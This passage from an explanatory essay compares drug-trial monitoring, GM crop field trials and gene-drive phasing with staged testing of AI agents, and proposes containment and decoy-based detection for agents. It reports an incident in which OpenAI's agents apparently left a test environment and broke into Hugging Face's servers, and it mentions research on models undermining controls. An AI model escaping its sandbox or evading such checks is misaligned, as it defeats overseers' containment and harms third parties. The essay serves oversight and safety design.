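The bound also assumes that reviewers would have noticed any harmful event in a "clean" test. If they catch only half of these events, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The result applies only to tasks like the ones in the test.

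### When many runs count as few

This calculation's weakest assumption is that failures are independent, because copies of one agent tend to fail together. Survey statisticians correct for a similar problem. They learn less from interviewing ten people in each of 100 households than from interviewing 1,000 people in separate households, because members of a household resemble each other.

The correction is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster and *r* is the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation measures how alike results within a cluster are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be about as informative.

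Suppose a developer reaches 30,000 tasks by writing 30 travel scenarios and running each 1,000 times. Even if *r* is only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99, so the 30,000 tasks provide only as much information as about 2,700 independent tasks. The bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 900. At a million tasks a day, that means up to about 1,100 harmful events a day instead of 100.

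More runs of the same scenarios would barely help, since with this *r* a single scenario can never count as more than 1/0.01, or 100, independent tasks. It would help more to add scenarios, since the same 30,000 tasks spread over 300 scenarios would count as about 15,000 independent tasks.

A developer needs an estimate of *r* but can't get one from a record with no failures, because all the results are the same. *r* may also be much higher than 0.01 for the faults that matter most. If one scenario in 100 makes the agent fail every time, a developer who tries 30 scenarios has a 74% chance of missing all the bad ones, even with a million runs of each. Agents that can communicate may also copy one another's mistakes, which makes them even more alike.

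The same problem affects comparisons between people. If an employee who is supposed to book by hand borrows a colleague's agent, the firm is no longer comparing people who use the agent with people who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several threats to a trial, including unauthorised use of AI by the comparison group, spillovers within teams and changes to the model during the study. It recommends fixing the model version and randomising by team where team members affect one another.

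### Tests that allow constant watching

Five interim analyses may suit a drug trial that lasts four years, but a firm running an agent will want to check after every task. Some statistical tests allow this without raising the false alarm rate. Abraham Wald developed the first well-known test of this kind during the Second World War, for inspecting military supplies.

Such a test could work like this for the booking agent. The firm wants to halt the trial if the rate of wrong bookings is above 0.5%, and is particularly worried that it might be 2%. The firm starts with a score of 1. After each booking, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result if the rate is 2%, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.5%. A wrong booking multiplies the score by 0.02/0.005, or 4. A correct one multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. The firm halts the trial if the score ever reaches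 20.

Two wrong bookings can't bring the score to the stopping threshold, because they raise it to 16 at most. Three wrong bookings stop the trial if the third comes by the 79th booking. After that, stopping the trial takes a fourth wrong booking by the 171st. Errors spread more thinly do not stop the trial, because the correct bookings between them lower the score.

The firm can check the score as often as it likes because the score behaves like a gambler's money. If the agent's error rate is 0.5% or lower, the score does not rise on average from one booking to the next, just as a gambler doesn't gain on average from fair or unfavourable bets. Someone who starts with one euro and makes only such bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever having 20 euros, however long they play. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. Allowing repeated checks usually means the test needs more data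 to reach a conclusion than a single test at a planned time would.

The guarantee can fail when errors are correlated. If an airline changes its website and the agent buys ten wrong tickets in an hour, the score will rise sharply, even if the agent's long-run error rate is acceptable. This matters little in a stopping rule for harm, because the firm would want to halt the agent promptly anyway.

Watching many measures creates false alarms, just as checking one measure many times does. A firm that runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level can expect five false alarms even if nothing is wrong. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, suggest methods that limit the proportion of false alarms among all alarms and stay valid as data accumulate. They write about predictive medical AI, not agents, and even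 there they find current monitoring sporadic and manual. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

Dolin and colleagues also stress that the correct answers often arrive late or not at all, so a test that updates after every booking has to wait until each booking has been checked.

### Who could fill the role at an AI company

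A data monitoring committee protects a drug trial partly by keeping interim results from the sponsor. It would be hard to keep an AI company from seeing an agent's results, because the agent runs on the company's own servers and its engineers need the logs to fix faults. For agents, the committee's main value would be to give outsiders access to the data the company already has.

The closest arrangement so far began in November 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would examine its safety work from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and they differ from a drug trial committee's in several ways.

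| | Typical data monitoring committee | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The sponsor appoints outside experts | Transluce supplies its own staff, subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Payment | Usually fees from the sponsor | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Results by group throughout the trial | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past transcripts, for six weeks |
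| Requests for more | The committee can ask for further analyses | OpenAI decides, and Transluce can publish the refusals |
| Publication | Results stay confidential during the trial | A public report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Power | Can recommend halting the trial | Can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |

Transluce is stricter about money than most drug trial committees, and it will tell the public more. But its task is to judge how good OpenAI's tests are, and under the published terms it has no part in deciding whether a trial continues. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could receive a recommendation to halt a trial, but its members are directors of the organisation under review.

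The other assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating, among other things, whether models in use by OpenAI's staff try to undermine controls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Its search for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed is probably the closest of these to a monitoring committee's work, although it concerns training rather than a real-world trial. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

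Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

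Even a committee with full access would need outside backing. A drug company that ignores its committee's advice will probably have to explain itself to the FDA when it applies for approval. An AI company that did so would answer mainly to its board and the public. A committee would also be too slow to stop an agent that completes thousands of tasks an hour. Automatic rules would have to pause the trial, and the committee would then decide whether and how the trial may restart.

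### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to examine it independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

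OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of clear violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust," said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," and added that its work requires a high degree of trust. It has not published details of the alleged violations.

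The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press and wrote that their abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

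The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts of Korbak's case may be at least partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still share something that company rules forbid. Whether he did depends on what he sent and what he was allowed to send, and neither is public.

A charter could prevent some of this uncertainty. In a drug trial, the charter specifies who prepares the confidential results and what the committee receives, so the statistician who hands them over is clearly following the rules. A charter for an AI trial could name the employees who deal with the committee, require the company to tell the committee its reasons before removing any of them, and list the records they must provide. The scope of METR's work on the Hugging Face incident was also in dispute. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote to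 OpenAI in September that the company had set the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four assessors it named in November. But according to NPR, Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without prior approval. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

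## Confined field trials of genetically modified crops, and their escapes

When a sponsor halts a drug trial, the patients stop taking the drug and nobody else receives it. A genetically modified crop can still have effects after researchers plough the trial under, because its pollen and seed may already have left the field and produced new plants. The rules for crop trials therefore address escape, a problem drug regulators seldom face.

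### The step-by-step principle

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs these trials in the European Union. Under the "step by step" principle in its preamble, developers gradually reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of its release, taking each step only if earlier results indicate that it is safe. A new maize might move from a laboratory to a greenhouse, then to a small plot, then to larger plots in several regions. Before anyone can sell it, it needs satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems its use could affect, so trials in Spain alone would not be enough for a crop meant for Finland.

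The binding articles require the developer to send the national authority a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan before each release. The authority normally has 90 days to reply, and the developer may not plant anything without its written consent. Afterwards the developer must report any risks that the trial revealed, and an application to sell the crop must include the trial data. If new information about the risks emerges at any point, the developer must act on it immediately, and the authority can change, suspend or end the release.

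Unlike the 3+3 rule, the directive doesn't specify a result that would keep a crop at its current step, so officials decide case by case. This is partly unavoidable, because a wind-pollinated grass and a potato grown from tubers spread in different ways.

### Inside a US permit

In the United States, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), an agency of the Department of Agriculture (USDA), regulates these trials. Its rules, in Part 340 of Title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), define a release as any use outside a laboratory, greenhouse or similar structure. Because a field doesn't physically contain the plants, permits rely on distance, cleaning and follow-up. Some plants qualify for a simpler process called notification. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for the introduction of a regulated article* (2012), APHIS responds to a notification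 within 30 days, and its acknowledgement covers a year of testing.

The main protection against stray pollen is the isolation distance, the minimum gap between the trial crop and any plants it could breed with. In a 2014 corn permit, APHIS told the developer to check the entire gap for corn plants every two to four weeks until the trial corn had finished flowering. The developer also had to treat ordinary corn grown in the trial for comparison as if it were modified.

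Many trials have border rows, unmodified plants around the edge that catch some of the pollen. In one permit, APHIS counted the border rows as part of the test and required a strip at least 50 feet wide outside them, with no crops for food or feed. The developer had to maintain the strip so that staff could find and destroy volunteers, which are plants that grow from stray seed. The developer also had to reserve planting and harvesting machines for the trial, so that they would not carry seed to other fields.

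After the harvest, the developer destroys any leftover material that could still grow, then keeps checking for volunteers, which are plants that sprout from material left behind. APHIS requires these checks in the planted area, the border rows, the perimeter and anywhere the developer disposed of living material. An older APHIS permit required the field data within six months of the end of the trial, and a report on the volunteers within three months of the end of monitoring.

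Developers must report an accidental release to APHIS immediately and confirm it in writing within 24 hours. They must also report within five working days if a plant turns out to be substantially different from the description in their application. A duty like the second would be valuable in a trial of an AI agent, because it applies even if nothing has left the site.

Most of these conditions have a counterpart for the booking agent.

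| Crop trial | Booking agent |
|---|---|
| Isolation distance, checked every few weeks | No passwords or networks shared with the firm's other systems, checked every few weeks |
| Border rows | A filter that holds outgoing messages for inspection |
| Empty strip around the plot | Accounts next to the site that nobody uses, so that any activity stands out |
| Ordinary plants in the plot treated as modified | Every file the agent could edit treated as edited |
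| Separate machines | A payment card and computers used only for the trial |
| Destruction of the crop | Keys revoked, copies deleted and scheduled jobs cancelled |
| Later checks for volunteers | Searches, months later, for anything still running |

APHIS inspects each release permit at least once. *USDA APHIS Compliance and Inspection Updates* (Grant, 2026) reports 505 inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, 91% of which found the developer in compliance.

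### Where the rules stand

In 2020 USDA replaced Part 340 with a new version, the SECURE rule, which focused on a plant's properties instead of how it was made. The rule also exempted some plants that conventional breeding could have produced. A federal court in California struck it down on December 2, 2024. One reason, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, was that the agency had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about this exemption. The court left earlier decisions in place, taking into account that at least 99 plants had already received exemptions.

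The ruling brought back the older rules. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency restarted permits, notifications and petitions between January and March 2025. A developer petitioning APHIS to release a crop from regulation must include reports from every authorised field trial. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) describes one such petition, which the agency announced that November.

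These rules may not last either. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), USDA asked whether its general rules on plant pests could replace Part 340, and wrote that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks from engineered plants. Even now, Part 340 mainly covers plants that contain genetic material from a plant pest. Grant notes that some plants with genes from other species and most gene-edited plants fall outside it.

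The EU has also created an exemption for some gene-edited plants from its rules on modified organisms. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, judged by the size and number of the genetic changes. Category 2 covers all other gene-edited plants, including any edited to tolerate herbicides, and remains under the rules on modified organisms. The authority decides whether a plant belongs in category 1 before any field trial, using data that do not depend on one. According to the European Commission, the regulation will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, the 2001 rules cover all these plants.

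An equivalent exemption for AI agents would let a developer skip stages after a small enough update. It would need a measure of update size that predicts how much the agent's behaviour will change. Reid and colleagues' point about reworded instructions suggests that counting changed lines won't work.

### Bentgrass in Oregon

Creeping bentgrass is a perennial grass used on golf courses. The Scotts Company and Monsanto developed a version that survives glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. *Pollen-Mediated Gene Flow* (Watrud, Lee and colleagues, 2005) puts the area planted in central Oregon in 2002 at about 162 hectares. The fields lay inside a 4,452-hectare control area designated by the state's agriculture department, according to *Long-distance GM pollen movement of creeping bentgrass using modeled wind trajectory analysis* (2007). A circle of that area would have a radius of less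 than 4 km.

The modified bentgrass first flowered in the summer of 2003. According to Holding's *GM gene crosses species*, scientists from the US Environmental Protection Agency used this flowering to test how far its pollen would travel. They collected seed from wild grasses and from "sentinel" plants, which were unmodified bentgrass at chosen points around the fields. They grew the seed in a greenhouse, sprayed the seedlings with glyphosate and tested the survivors for the resistance gene.

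*Evidence for landscape-level, pollen-mediated gene flow from genetically modified creeping bentgrass* (Watrud et al., 2004) reports the gene in offspring of 75 of the 138 sentinels and 29 of the 69 wild plants. Most of the affected plants were within 2 km downwind of the fields. The farthest affected sentinel was 21 km away and the farthest affected wild plant 14 km. A plant counted if even one of its seedlings was resistant, so these figures show how widely the pollen spread but don't measure how much of it travelled that far.

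Distance failed to contain the pollen, and the scientists discovered this within about a year because they had looked for it. Canada's Plant Biosafety Office listed a minimum isolation distance of 300 metres for creeping bentgrass, but the pollen in Oregon travelled 70 times that far.

Earlier, smaller trials were unlikely to reveal this. *Pollen-mediated gene flow from transgenic perennial creeping bentgrass* points out that most studies of gene movement take place in greenhouses or on plots too small to capture its extent. If, for example, one pollination in ten million happened more than 10 km away, a plot that produced a million pollinations would probably have none at that distance, but a field 400 times as large would have about 40. A boundary can therefore look secure in an early stage simply because the trial is small.

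Scotts destroyed the crop after the 2003 harvest and tried to remove the escaped plants. In 2007 it agreed to a $500,000 civil penalty, which The Nature Institute attributes to breaches of permit conditions and the accidental release. The grass survived in parts of Oregon and Idaho, and USDA deregulated it in 2017.

### Rice in 2006

In January 2006 an overseas customer of Riceland Foods, an Arkansas farmers' cooperative, found traces of a modified gene in American long-grain rice. Riceland ran its own tests that spring and contacted Bayer, which owned the gene. Bayer identified it as part of LLRICE601, an experimental rice in its LibertyLink line that tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. Bayer told USDA at the end of July, and the government announced the discovery in August.

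The field trials had ended in 2001, so the rice had gone unnoticed for more than four years. APHIS investigated for over a year but could not establish whether pollen had crossed between fields or someone had mixed up seed. Either way, the gene had entered the seed supply of Cheniere, a commercial variety, and farmers who had never heard of the trial multiplied it every time they planted.

USDA saw no danger to health and approved LLRICE601 in November 2006 because it closely resembled two types of rice the department had already cleared. But European buyers demanded tests, Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and prices fell. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle claims from about 11,000 growers.

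### Wheat in 2013

In the spring of 2013, a farmer in eastern Oregon sprayed a fallow field with glyphosate and noticed that some wheat plants survived. Scientists at Oregon State University tested samples, found a resistance gene and alerted USDA. Monsanto had developed the wheat but never sold it, and its last trial in Oregon had ended in 2001.

APHIS interviewed nearly 300 people and never found out how the wheat had reached the field, so nobody knows which barrier failed. It found no sign of the wheat in commercial supplies, although Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases. In 2014 more of Monsanto's modified wheat turned up at a research centre in Montana where the company had run trials until 2003. There, the checks for volunteer plants had evidently missed some seed or ended too early. Since 2016 APHIS has required a full permit for wheat trials, instead of accepting notifications.

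### How good the record is

These three cases come from a system that authorises thousands of trial sites a year. Grant counts 4,165 authorised release sites in the 2025 fiscal year and 848 locations where developers planted. APHIS sent 128 notices of noncompliance, and the most common problem was a late or missing report. Eleven violations involved an unauthorised release or planting in an unauthorised area, roughly one for every 77 planting locations.

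The known escapes have also done little physical harm. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed six unauthorised releases into food, animal feed or crops grown for either. It found no evidence that any had affected human or animal health, though some had led to lost export sales. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (Quemada, 2022) notes that farmers in 26 countries grew 192 million hectares of engineered crops in 2018, and that major scientific bodies agree that food from approved varieties is safe. A critic could reasonably conclude that the rules are more burdensome than the risks justify.

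The record is weaker evidence about whether trials stay inside their sites. An inspector who finds the right border rows and clean machines can confirm that the developer followed the permit, but not that the pollen stayed on the site. The Accountability Office also reported that the total number of unauthorised releases into the environment was unknown. The harm was small largely because a gene for surviving a weedkiller does nothing to a person who eats the rice. An AI agent that leaves its test site with a working payment card could do damage within minutes, so a similar rate of escape would be much harder to accept.

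### Detection beyond the site

An isolation distance is an estimate of how far pollen travels, and it can be wrong. The list of websites that a booking agent can supposedly reach can also be wrong. To find out whether the agent has reached anything else, a firm has to monitor all of the agent's traffic, not only the traffic to the listed websites.

A firm can't look everywhere. A circle with a radius of 21 km covers 110 times the area of one with a radius of 2 km, and the internet has no edge. Sentinel plants made it possible to sample at chosen points instead. For the booking agent, a firm could set up decoys outside the site, such as a fake travel agency, an unused mailbox or a file of invalid card numbers, which the agent would have no reason to touch during its work. An untouched decoy is only weak evidence that the agent stayed inside, since it may have gone elsewhere, but a visit to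 one would show that the boundary had failed.

Detection also depends on recognising what escaped. The bentgrass scientists could screen seedlings with an ordinary weedkiller because the gene they were looking for let its carriers survive it. An agent's emails look like anyone else's, and although the firm could label everything the agent sends through the firm's network, messages sent by another route wouldn't carry the label. The developer's record of the model's outputs is more reliable if the model runs only on the developer's servers, because the agent then can't act without leaving an entry in that record.

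A customer found the escaped rice and a farmer found the escaped wheat, and neither was involved in the trials. Investigators could still trace both crops to a company because the developers had kept records and samples to compare them with. Anyone running an agent trial should therefore keep its logs long after the last stage and publish a contact for outsiders who notice something odd. For example, a hotel that receives 40 cancellations from an unfamiliar address needs to be able to find out whose agent sent them and whom to call.

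## Gene drives: phased testing of an organism built to spread

Crop regulators consider it a failure when a modified gene spreads beyond its plot, but a gene drive is meant to spread. It is a stretch of DNA that is passed to far more than half of its carrier's offspring, so it can become common in a wild population even if it doesn't help its carriers survive. Researchers mostly hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that transmit malaria, which kills more than 600,000 people a year. Gene drives are difficult to test in stages because a small first release may grow into a full one without anyone deciding to expand it.

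### How a drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of each chromosome and passes one to each of its offspring, so an ordinary modified gene on one copy reaches about half the offspring. Most current gene drives raise that share using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool in which a guide molecule directs Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, to a particular place. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the drive on one chromosome cuts the matching place on the other. The cell usually repairs the cut by using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive onto the cut chromosome.

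Let *q* be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, and *c* the conversion rate, the chance that the drive copies itself across. If mosquitoes mate at random, *q*² of them have two copies of the drive and 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one. A mosquito with one copy passes it to (1 + *c*)/2 of its offspring instead of half. If the drive has no effect on survival or breeding, its share in the next generation is

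*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × (1 + *c*)/2 = *q*(1 + *c*(1 − *q*)).

With *c* = 0, the drive's share stays at *q*. With *c* = 0.9, its share almost doubles each generation while it is rare, and a drive that starts at 1% of the population passes 90% in nine generations.

| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share carrying the drive | 1% | 3.6% | 12% | 37% | 80% | 95% |

Making the release smaller does little to delay the drive. *Can CRISPR gene drive work in pest and beneficial haplodiploid species?* uses the same conversion rate with a release of 0.1%, and the drive passes 50% in 11 generations. By the formula, it passes 90% in 13, only four generations later than a release ten times as large. Malaria mosquitoes go through ten or more generations a year, so cutting the release by 90% delays the spread by a few months.

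Real drives usually reduce their carriers' reproductive success. According to *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018), a rare drive increases when *f*(1 + *c*) > 1, where *f* is a carrier's reproductive success relative to a wild insect's. At *c* = 0.9, a drive can spread even if its carriers have only 53% as many offspring as wild insects.

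Cells also sometimes repair the cut without the template, which leaves a mutated site that the drive can no longer cut. These resistant copies accumulate, and if the drive reduces its carriers' survival or reproduction, they eventually displace it. Some scientists had therefore suggested that resistance might protect wild populations from an escaped drive.

### How few escapees it takes

Noble and colleagues tested that hope in simulations of 500 animals, with a drive that converts half the time and reduces its carriers' reproduction by 10%. After a small release, the drive either died out early, because the first carriers happened to leave few descendants, or took hold and typically peaked at around 40% of gene copies. Releasing ten animals nearly guaranteed that it would take hold. Resistance later made the drive less common, but only after most of the population had changed.

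They then split the population into five groups of 100 and released 15 carriers into one of them. When one individual migrated between groups every two generations, the drive was virtually certain to invade at least one other group. To keep the drive's average peak below 10%, more than half of the population would have to be resistant beforehand. Measured natural resistance in flour beetles averages about 10%.

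These models leave out some things that might slow a drive. A drive needs a larger release to spread among animals that have many surviving young per mating, probably a few dozen for malaria mosquitoes instead of ten. The simulations also cover only drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses one, for instance by making females with two copies sterile, might wipe out the local insects and itself before any carrier reaches the next population.

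### The National Academies' five phases

The National Academies report of 2016 sets out a pathway with five phases.

| Phase | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Research preparation | On paper | Set goals, thresholds for success and limits on spread |
| 1. Laboratory research | Small cages, greenhouses, tanks | Find out whether the drive works, stays stable over generations and can be stopped |
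| 2. Field-based research | Large outdoor cages, islands, places where escapees would not survive | See whether the organism behaves the same way in natural conditions |
| 3. Staged environmental release | A series of open releases | Measure spread, benefit and effects on other species |
| 4. Post-release surveillance | Wherever the drive has gone | Check that the benefit lasts and watch for changes |

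In phase 0, researchers, funders and regulators agree on a target product profile, which lists the minimum results the product must achieve. Drug developers also use such profiles. The committee's invented example requires more than 95% of the target species to take up the drive, and the target population to fall by more than 60% within a year of release. More than 98% of the modified organisms must survive. Interbreeding with related local species must stay below 1% over ten generations, and the whole programme must cost no more than the current method.

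These thresholds inform the decision at the end of each phase, but the example sets no numerical limit on harm to predators or competitors. The interbreeding threshold is useful only in a cage, because in the wild a drive with the conversion rate given above would have reached 99% of the population by the time anyone had ten generations of data.

The committee wants researchers to study ways of limiting the damage from an escape before phase 2 begins. During phase 2, they should mark the organisms, for example with a fluorescent protein, so that staff can recognise them, and ask neighbours to report sightings. If the plan for stopping the trial relies on insecticide, they should first check that the test insects aren't resistant to it.

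Researchers can return to earlier phases of the pathway, but if they go back to the laboratory, the insects they have already released will keep breeding.

For this reason, the committee says that monitoring must be in place before the release. Once the drive has changed the population, researchers can't go back and measure the predators and competitors that lived with it before. They also have little time to set up monitoring after a release. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, a team that finds no drive in 150 mosquitoes, which carry 300 gene copies, can rule out only a share above about 1%. A drive at 1% in a newly invaded population would pass 90% in about nine generations. If the team spent the first four generations hiring staff and buying traps, the drive would be at 12% when it started work.

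### What the World Health Organization changed

The committee adapted its pathway from 2014 advice from the World Health Organization (WHO), which WHO revised in its *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021). The new edition keeps four phases, from laboratory studies to monitoring after adoption, with "go" and "no-go" criteria between them. Trials that measure human disease need an independent data and safety monitoring board, another name for a data monitoring committee.

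For drives that sustain themselves and spread widely, however, WHO says that separate phases may not be possible after the laboratory, and it expects "a sequence of expanding releases" instead. The insects may expand the release themselves, whether or not the researchers are ready for the next one. The decision to leave the laboratory is therefore the last one that anyone can be sure of enforcing, so WHO puts more weight on laboratory safety tests and a thorough risk assessment before phase 2.

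Under the proposed safety standard for that decision, developers would need a well-reasoned case that the modified mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than unmodified ones, and no more harm to the ecosystem than other methods of mosquito control. Insecticides kill many harmless insects, so the ecosystem requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds.

WHO also recommends that countries in a region notify one another and reach agreement before anyone introduces an insect that can cross borders by itself. Otherwise, a village and its national regulator can consent to a trial even if no one has asked the next country the mosquitoes could reach. The National Academies committee had similarly noted that existing rules manage the risk of modified organisms by containing them, which fits poorly when the organisms are meant to spread.

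### Drives with built-in limits

Engineers can also limit the drive itself. In a split drive, they put the gene for Cas9 elsewhere in the genome, where it passes to only half the offspring, like any other gene. The rest of the drive can copy itself only in animals that inherit both parts, so the copying stops as Cas9 becomes rarer.

*A confinable home-and-rescue gene drive for population modification* describes such a test in caged fruit flies. Both parts started at 25% of gene copies in some cages and 37.5% in others. Six generations later, Cas9 had fallen to about 4% and 10%, respectively, while the modification it drove had risen to about 68% and 74% and was holding steady. A split drive limits further spread as Cas9 disappears, but it doesn't remove the modification that has already spread.

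A daisy-chain drive extends the idea. The first part drives the second and the second drives the third, but nothing drives the first, so the parts die out one after another. *Gene drive-modified organisms* (Devos, Bonsall and colleagues, 2021) classes both designs as self-limiting. Researchers could also give the insects a gene for a toxin and a gene for immunity to it, so that the drive destroys itself over time or when researchers apply a chemical.

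A threshold drive spreads only if it starts out common. Suppose matings between modified and wild insects produce no surviving young. If modified insects make up 10% of the population, nine in ten of their matings fail, compared with one in ten for wild insects, and the modified type dies out. At 90%, the failure rates reverse and the wild type dies out. Ten insects that escaped from a laboratory would therefore die out. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* that standard cut-and-copy drives have no such protection, and they model alternatives that do.

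WHO notes that limiting how long the mosquitoes persist or how far they spread means more releases are needed to keep disease down over a wide area. The countries with the most malaria can least afford to breed and distribute insects for decades, which is much of the appeal of a drive that needs only one small release.

### Reversal drives

If a drive caused trouble, researchers might release a second drive to overwrite it. This reversal drive would replace the first drive's change with a slightly altered version of the original sequence that the first drive could not cut. Scientists have done this in the laboratory, and the National Academies committee wanted the method studied before any field trial.

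A reversal drive would leave its own Cas9 and guide molecule in the population, where they might keep damaging DNA. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* objects that this replaces one modified population with another. A reversal drive is also no faster than the original drive. With a 90% conversion rate and a starting frequency of 1%, it needs nine generations to exceed a frequency of 90%, and the original drive may reach new populations in the meantime. Restoring the gene also doesn't restore the ecosystem. If a predator has died out for lack of prey, someone must reintroduce it.

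One less drastic proposal is to breed and release mosquitoes that naturally resist a suppression drive. These insects would have a large advantage in a population full of sterile females. Another is to keep a stock of wild insects to restore the population later. None of these methods has stopped a drive in the field. In 2021, Devos and colleagues wrote that there was currently no way to recall a drive.

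### Can a field trial be confined?

Noble and colleagues' warning was about the National Academies' phase 2. They argued that a drive might cross borders even from a seemingly isolated island, and that developers should prioritize drives that exhaust themselves. They considered self-sustaining drives best suited to purposes such as malaria prevention, where the aim is to change every wild population of a species.

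*Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) explores the risk of using gene drives for conservation. New Zealand plans to eliminate its rats, stoats and possums by 2050, and was reportedly considering drives. Possums are pests there but native to Australia, so a drive that worked in New Zealand could do serious harm if one carrier reached Australia.

In *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024), developers of malaria gene drives accept that islands don't fully contain mosquitoes, which travel on ships, aircraft and high-altitude winds. They suggest islands in Lake Victoria as a compromise, because these are partly isolated but ecologically similar to the mainland. But they reject isolation as a general requirement, because many African countries have no suitable island and a drive may behave differently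 on an island than on the continent.

They argue mainly from precedent. Between 1981 and 1995, scientists released a South American wasp 125 times in 22 African countries to control the cassava mealybug, a crop pest. Australia released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that hinders dengue, on its mainland. Both were meant to spread and persist, and the authorities relied on risk assessment beforehand rather than on isolation or a means of reversal.

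Governments have accepted irreversible releases, and some worked very well, but these precedents don't show that risk assessment reliably identifies harmful releases. Australia also released the cane toad in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane, and the toad is still spreading and poisoning native predators.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Both think that nobody can guarantee to confine a self-sustaining drive outdoors, and that malaria is the strongest case for using one. They disagree about whether a trial needs to be confined. Early spread matters less if the drive is safe and is meant to reach every malaria mosquito in Africa anyway. But trials are supposed to help establish whether the drive is safe, and the first one would put much of the continent at risk if it is not.

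Spread also makes a drive's effects harder to measure. The best test of its effect on malaria would randomly assign some villages to receive it and compare them with the rest, but the drive may reach the comparison villages too. Connolly and colleagues suggest wide buffer zones, or measuring malaria only in the middle of each area. Either gives researchers limited time before the drive reaches all the comparison villages. That might be too short to see a slow harm, such as the malaria parasite evolving to get around the modification.

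Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence before they can weigh a gene drive's benefits against its risks. But people continue to die of malaria while countries wait for that evidence, and bed nets and insecticides are becoming less effective.

### Field work in 2026

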